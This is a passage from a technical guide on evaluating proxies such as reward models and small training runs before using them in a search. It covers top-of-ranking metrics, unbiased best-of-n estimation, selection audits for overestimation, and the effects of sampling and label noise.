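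The correlation depends on the range of quality among the reward models as well as their number. Malik and colleagues included many poor ones, which are easy to tell from good ones. Frick and colleagues chose only strong ones, and the seven in *R-Align* differed by less than four percentage points on HelpSteer3. This range restriction, described earlier, would lower the correlation even if accuracy were equally informative in every study. The evidence therefore supports using accuracy to reject poor reward models more strongly than it supports using accuracy to choose between good ones.

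Simulated true rewards add another uncertainty. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, the true objective and the proxies came from the same starting model and differed only in their flipped labels, whereas real reward models and human judges differ in many more ways. In the same paper, accuracy predicted best-of-n results less well for reward models trained on different parts of the data than for reward models of different sizes trained on the same data.

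Shang and colleagues took their true rewards from ArmoRM, one of the nine reward models that Frick and colleagues tested with human voters. The language model trained on ArmoRM was rated 1189 and the original model 1178, a difference within the margins of error. A higher ArmoRM score is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer the trained model.

Frick and colleagues avoided this problem by using human votes, but their results may not apply to reinforcement learning. In their version of DPO, the reward model scored one fixed batch of responses before training began. In PPO and RLOO, it scores new responses as the policy changes, so the policy has more opportunity to find and exploit the reward model's errors.

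## How should a proxy be tested before a search relies on it?

Correlation and pairwise accuracy help to reject poor proxies, but before relying on a proxy, a user needs to know how good the candidates selected with it will be. The most direct tests use the proxy to select candidates and then measure their true values.

### Metrics for the top of a ranking

Suppose a proxy ranks six designs, and someone has measured the true value of all six.

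| Proxy's rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 6 | 9 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 1 |

Over the whole list, Spearman's coefficient is 0.49 and Kendall's is 0.33. Other metrics concentrate on the top of the list.

**Regret@k** is the regret left after a user measures the proxy's top k candidates and keeps the best. Here regret@1 is 4, regret@2 and regret@3 are both 1, and regret@4 is 0. Only the best design on the shortlist affects the metric, so a shortlist with designs worth 9 and 1 scores the same as one with designs worth 9 and 8.

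Isik, Fahrbach and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training*, use the same name for a different quantity. They compare each design on the shortlist with the design in the same position on the ideal shortlist, then average the shortfalls. For k = 3, the shortfalls are 4, 0 and 4, so their version gives 2.67 instead of 1. This takes the whole shortlist into account, but it penalises a proxy that finds the right three designs but lists them in the wrong order.

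**Top-k recall** is the share of the k best candidates that appear in the proxy's top k. It is 0 for k = 1, 1/2 for k = 2 and 2/3 for k = 3. It doesn't measure how much value a miss loses, so replacing a design worth 10 with one worth 9.9 counts the same as replacing it with one worth 0.

**NDCG** (normalised discounted cumulative gain) adds up the true values, giving less weight to lower positions:

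DCG = Σ yᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

Here yᵢ is the true value of the candidate at the proxy's rank i. NDCG divides this sum by the sum for a perfect ranking. For the top three designs, NDCG is 12.7/18.7, or 0.68.

NDCG is higher when a proxy places valuable candidates early, but even a poor ranking can score high. Over all six designs, this proxy has an NDCG of 0.88, while a random order averages 0.82 and the reverse of the right order gets 0.65. The metric also depends on the zero point of the true values. Adding 100 to every true value would raise the NDCG of the reversed order to 0.98 without changing any regret. Users should therefore compare a proxy's NDCG with that of a random order.

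**Top-weighted rank correlation** gives more weight to pairs that include a leading candidate. One version of Kendall's coefficient weights each pair by 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are the true ranks of the two candidates. The proxy misorders five of the 15 pairs, and three of those five include the best design, so the coefficient is 0.13, compared with 0.33 without weights. Weighting by the proxy's ranks instead gives 0.25, so a report should specify the weights. Like other rank correlations, this one doesn't measure how much true value a mistake loses.

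### Best-of-n curves

One batch of N measured candidates is enough for a whole best-of-n curve, as an earlier section explained. Drawing separate groups for each n would waste samples, as *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a language model that answers questions with a web browser, points out. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) derives the average over every possible group of n as follows:

1. Sort the batch by proxy score, highest first.
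2. The candidate at rank j wins if the group includes it and none of the j − 1 candidates above it.
3. The other n − 1 members must then come from the N − j candidates below it. The number of such groups is C(N − j, n − 1), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.
4. Dividing by C(N, n), the number of possible groups, gives the probability that this candidate wins.

estimate = Σ yⱼ × C(N − j, n − 1) / C(N, n)

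If several candidates tie, each gets the average true value of the tied candidates. The estimate is unbiased because a random group of n candidates from the batch has the same distribution as n fresh candidates.

For n = 2, there are 15 pairs of designs. The first-ranked design ranks higher in 5 of them, the second-ranked in 4, and so on, so the estimate is (5×6 + 4×9 + 3×2 + 2×10 + 1×4)/15, or 6.4.

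| n | Average true value with the proxy | With a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| 2 | 6.40 | 7.60 |
| 3 | 6.50 | 8.80 |
| 4 | 6.53 | 9.47 |
| 5 | 6.50 | 9.83 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 10.00 |

The gap between the columns is the average regret at each n. The proxy gains little beyond n = 2 because its top-ranked design is worth only 6. But the last point on the curve depends on a single design, so a real test should average the curves from many prompts or pools.

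Frick and colleagues summarise such curves by their highest point, their value at n = 32 and the squared gap between the chosen response and the best one. On a coding benchmark, many of the curves rose and then fell. The highest point overstates how useful those proxies are, because a user would have to know where to stop to reach it. Gui and colleagues instead choose a limit on n using half of the data and check it on the other half.

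They also warn against assuming that a rising curve will keep rising beyond the largest n tested, since it may later fall, as in the earlier example with flawed responses.

Choosing n from the curve takes more data than drawing the curve. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) give the example of a 100-question benchmark, where 64 answers per question, or 6,400 in all, are enough to estimate every point up to n = 64. But the highest point may be highest by luck, so a user who chooses it needs a margin of error that holds for all 64 points at once. A standard method needs 192,000 answers to reach a margin of about 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. Their method needed 79,133, partly because it returns to every question in each round, so differences in difficulty between questions don't add noise.

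### Small training runs that guide data curation

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, applied regret@k to choosing training text for a language model. Training a full-size model on every candidate dataset costs too much, so developers often train small models and compare their validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text held back from training.

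The researchers compared 23 data recipes that differed in their sources, quality filters and removal of repeated text. The proxies had 70 to 125 million parameters, and the target models had 774 million and 1 billion. The researchers defined the true objective as the lowest loss each recipe reached on the target model after they tuned the training settings for that recipe. Many earlier comparisons used the same settings for every recipe, but developers normally tune the settings after choosing the data.

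With standard learning rates, which control the size of each training step, the small models' rankings had a Spearman correlation below 0.75 with the true ranking. If a team tried only the first few recipes (the top k) on the small models' list, its best result could have a loss more than 0.25 above the best available, a gap called regret@k. In the usual units, a gap of 0.25 means the model gives the correct next word a probability about 22% lower, as a geometric mean. With much lower learning rates, the correlation exceeded 0.92 for all three small models, and regret@k was consistently lower.

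A simplified calculation for one training step shows why the learning rate matters. If η is the learning rate, the step reduces the validation loss by about

ηa − η²b/2

Here a measures how well the training data pushes the model in the direction the validation text requires, and b measures the effect of curvature in the loss. Suppose recipe A has a = 1 and b = 10, while recipe B has a = 0.8 and b = 4.

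| Learning rate | Reduction with A | Reduction with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.0078 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

At the low learning rate, the first term dominates and A ranks first. At the higher rate, B ranks first because A has a larger curvature term. The researchers saw a reversal like this when they used two similar learning rates to compare a public dataset with a version from which repeated text had been removed more strictly.

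Wang and colleagues recommend training small proxy language models with learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The models then learn too slowly to be useful on their own, but their rankings are more reliable and vary less between runs. The supporting theorem covers only a simple type of model, and the experiments stop at 1 billion parameters and a single pass through the data.

Random variation between training runs can also show how much regret is acceptable. Isik and colleagues searched for the best settings for models that predict advert clicks. Changing only the random starting values moved a model's loss by about 0.1%, so they treated any regret below 0.1% as negligible. On a public dataset, their search kept regret below that level with as little as a tenth of the usual training data.

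### Auditing what the proxy selects

Regret and recall require the true value of every candidate in a pool. Ma and Zhao propose an audit that measures only the proxy's choices. The user first fixes the trained proxy, the source of candidates, the pool size N and a tolerance for error, such as 5% of the range of true values. The audit then has five steps:

1. Draw a fresh pool of N candidates.
2. Let the proxy score them and choose the one with the highest score.
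3. Measure the true value of that candidate.
4. Record a failure if its score exceeds its true value by more than the tolerance.
5. Repeat with new pools and calculate the share of failures.

Each round costs one true measurement, however large the pool.

A test on random candidates cannot replace the audit. For the two linear proxies from the breast-cancer task, it gave almost the same overestimation rate, 24.7% and 25.2%, but their failure rates in pools of 1,000 were 0% and 100%. Failure depends on whether the proxy overestimates the candidates it scores highest, and a random sample contains few of those.

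If a proxy overestimates a share p of random candidates, its failure rate in pools of N can be anywhere from 0 to 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. To guarantee a failure rate below 1% in pools of 100, a test on random candidates would have to show that p is below about 0.01%, which takes around 30,000 measurements without an overestimate. This test would also reject some safe proxies. For example, one cautious proxy overestimated 4.8% of random candidates, but its choices from pools of 100 never failed.

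The audit needs 299 rounds without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of T rounds without a failure would be 0.99ᵀ, which first falls below 5% at T = 299. An audit that allows one failure needs 473 rounds. To pass reliably, a proxy must fail much less than 1% of the time, since one that fails 0.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 rounds without a failure.

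Passing shows only that the proxy rarely overestimates the candidates it chooses. A proxy that always chose a mediocre candidate and scored it accurately would also pass. To test for regret, Ma and Zhao also measure a fresh random candidate in each round. The rate at which this candidate beats the proxy's choice by more than the tolerance is the selection-based statistic from their comparison of 432 proxies.

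The chance that regret exceeds the tolerance is at most N times this rate, because any of the N candidates in the pool could be the one that beats the proxy's choice. Certifying that this chance is at most 1% for pools of 100 therefore takes about 30,000 rounds, with two measurements each. Ma and Zhao prove that no audit can do much better in the worst case. The limit is also pessimistic, because a fresh candidate is sometimes better than the whole pool. With a very small tolerance, even a perfect proxy's choice from 100 candidates would lose to a fresh one about 1% of the time, which would put the limit near 100% although the proxy has no regret.

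Establishing a minimum value for the proxy's choices takes less testing. After 120 rounds in which the proxy chooses from pools of 100 candidates, the user takes the 12th-lowest measured value among its choices as a floor. With 95% confidence, at most 20% of future choices will fall below that floor. In a test of 16 proxies, no more than 15% of any proxy's choices fell below its floor. When floors were instead based on the proxy's errors for 120 random candidates, up to 99% of choices fell below them.

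An audit is no longer valid once the proxy, the source of candidates, the pool size or the true objective changes. When Ma and Zhao mixed weaker neural networks into the source, the share of choices below the old floor rose gradually, first passing 20% when about a fifth of the distribution had changed and reaching 27% when two fifths had. Repeating the audit restored a valid floor in all 48 cases. When they changed the objective to accuracy on other image datasets, the proxies' Spearman correlation hardly moved, so checking it would not have revealed that the old floor no longer applied.

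Whether an audit is worthwhile depends on how many choices it will cover. In the neural network task, Ma and Zhao used audited proxies to find networks in the best 1% and measured each network the proxies chose. Finding 100 of these networks took about a fourteenth as many measurements as random testing, including those used to train and audit the proxy. Finding four took about the same number of measurements with either method.

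A chemist who can test only 12 molecules cannot establish much about a proxy's reliability, because even 12 successes in a row show only that the failure rate is below 22%. It is better to use the 12 tests on the proxy's top choices and report the measured values. Ma and Zhao recommend reporting only measured values in any case. In one of their searches, a proxy trained on poor candidates predicted a value of 0.43 for its choice, but the true value was 0.34.

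### Sampling error and noisy true values

Small tests give imprecise correlations. Suppose 30 random candidates give a linear correlation of 0.6. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate 95% interval:

1. Convert r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is 0.69.
2. The standard error of z is 1/√(30 − 3), or 0.19, so the interval for z runs from 0.32 to 1.07.
3. Convert the two ends back to correlations, which gives 0.31 to 0.79.

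In the joint normal case, this proxy could achieve between 31% and 79% of the possible gain. With 300 candidates, that range would narrow to 52–67%.

The published intervals in the data-curation study reflect variation between the three training runs of each recipe, not uncertainty from which recipes were chosen. If the 23 recipes were a random sample, a correlation of 0.75 would have an interval of about 0.49 to 0.89, and one of 0.92 would have an interval of about 0.82 to 0.97.

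To compare two proxies, users should test both on the same candidates and calculate an interval for the difference. One way is to resample the candidates many times and recalculate the difference each time. If the candidates come in groups, such as responses to the same prompt, users should resample whole groups.

Noise in the true values lowers correlations as well. If the true values have a standard deviation of σ and the measurements add independent noise with a standard deviation of s, then

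measured correlation = actual correlation × √(σ² / (σ² + s²))

With σ = 10 and s = 5, the factor is 0.89. A proxy with an actual correlation of 0.8 appears to have one of 0.72, and even a perfect proxy reaches only 0.89. Averaging four measurements per candidate raises the factor to 0.97. Noise matters more among the leading candidates, because their true values are closer together. If σ is only 3 among them, the factor for a single measurement falls to 0.51.

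Wrong preference labels have a similar effect on pairwise accuracy. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a proxy with a true accuracy of 80% has an expected measured accuracy of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. However, measured accuracy can be too high if the proxy and the labels share mistakes, which can happen when similar language models supply both.

The optimizer's curse also applies to noisy measurements, where it makes regret look larger. If six designs are equally good and the measurements have a standard deviation of 1, a proxy whose regret is always 0 appears to have an average regret of 1.27. Measuring the leading candidates again and using only the new values removes this bias.

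Using the same noisy scores to choose a candidate and to grade it creates the opposite bias, an overestimate. Shah and Li (2026) show in *Holdout Best-of-N* that grading each winner with a single fresh score removes this bias. The fresh score is an unbiased estimate of the judge's average score, which may still differ from true quality. *WebGPT* graded chosen answers with a second reward model trained on separate data, because the first might have overrated them.

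On a random test sample, top-k metrics are noisier than correlations because they depend on only a few candidates. A top-5 recall of 0.6 means the proxy found three of the five best designs, and finding one more would raise recall to 0.8.

Best-of-n estimates have the same weakness. By the reweighting formula given earlier, 500 random candidates provide about as much information on best-of-16 as 60 winners would. If two proxies have correlations of 0.5 and 0.6 in the joint normal case, their correlations differ by about 3.5 standard errors of a single estimate, but their best-of-16 gains differ by only about 1.6 standard errors. A correlation can therefore detect a general difference between proxies with less data, but a top-k metric measures what the search will gain, so both are worth reporting.

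### Which test for which search

The table lists common uses of a proxy and the tests that suit each one. For uses where the size of the scores matters, the tests include a measure of error or spread.

| Use of the proxy | Main metric | Second metric | Sample to test on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Best-of-n curve up to the n in use | Pairwise accuracy or rank correlation within each prompt | Fresh responses from the same language model |
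| Shortlist of k for true measurement | Regret@k | Top-k recall | Complete pools with known true values, similar to the real ones |
| Repeated choices without measurement | Failure rate in a selection audit | Average true value of the choices | The proxy's choices from fresh pools of the size in use |
| Evolutionary search | Kendall's coefficient within each batch | True value of the final candidates | Batches from several stages of the search |
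| Gradient ascent on a surrogate | True value of the designs it produces | Rank correlation among those designs | Designs from several stages of the search |
| Policy gradient | True reward after short training runs | Pairwise accuracy and spread of scores within each prompt | The policy's own responses at several stages |
| Bayesian optimisation | Rank correlation | Calibration of the uncertainties | Held-out candidates, including some that the search chose |
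| Threshold or safety limit | Share of accepted candidates that fail | MAE near the limit | Accepted candidates, especially those close to the limit |
| Scores combined with costs or other scores | Regret on the combined objective | MAE of each proxy in shared units | Candidates that lead on the combined score |
| Step rewards for choosing a policy | Rank correlation of whole returns | STARC or EPIC distance | Routes with the same start, from several policies |
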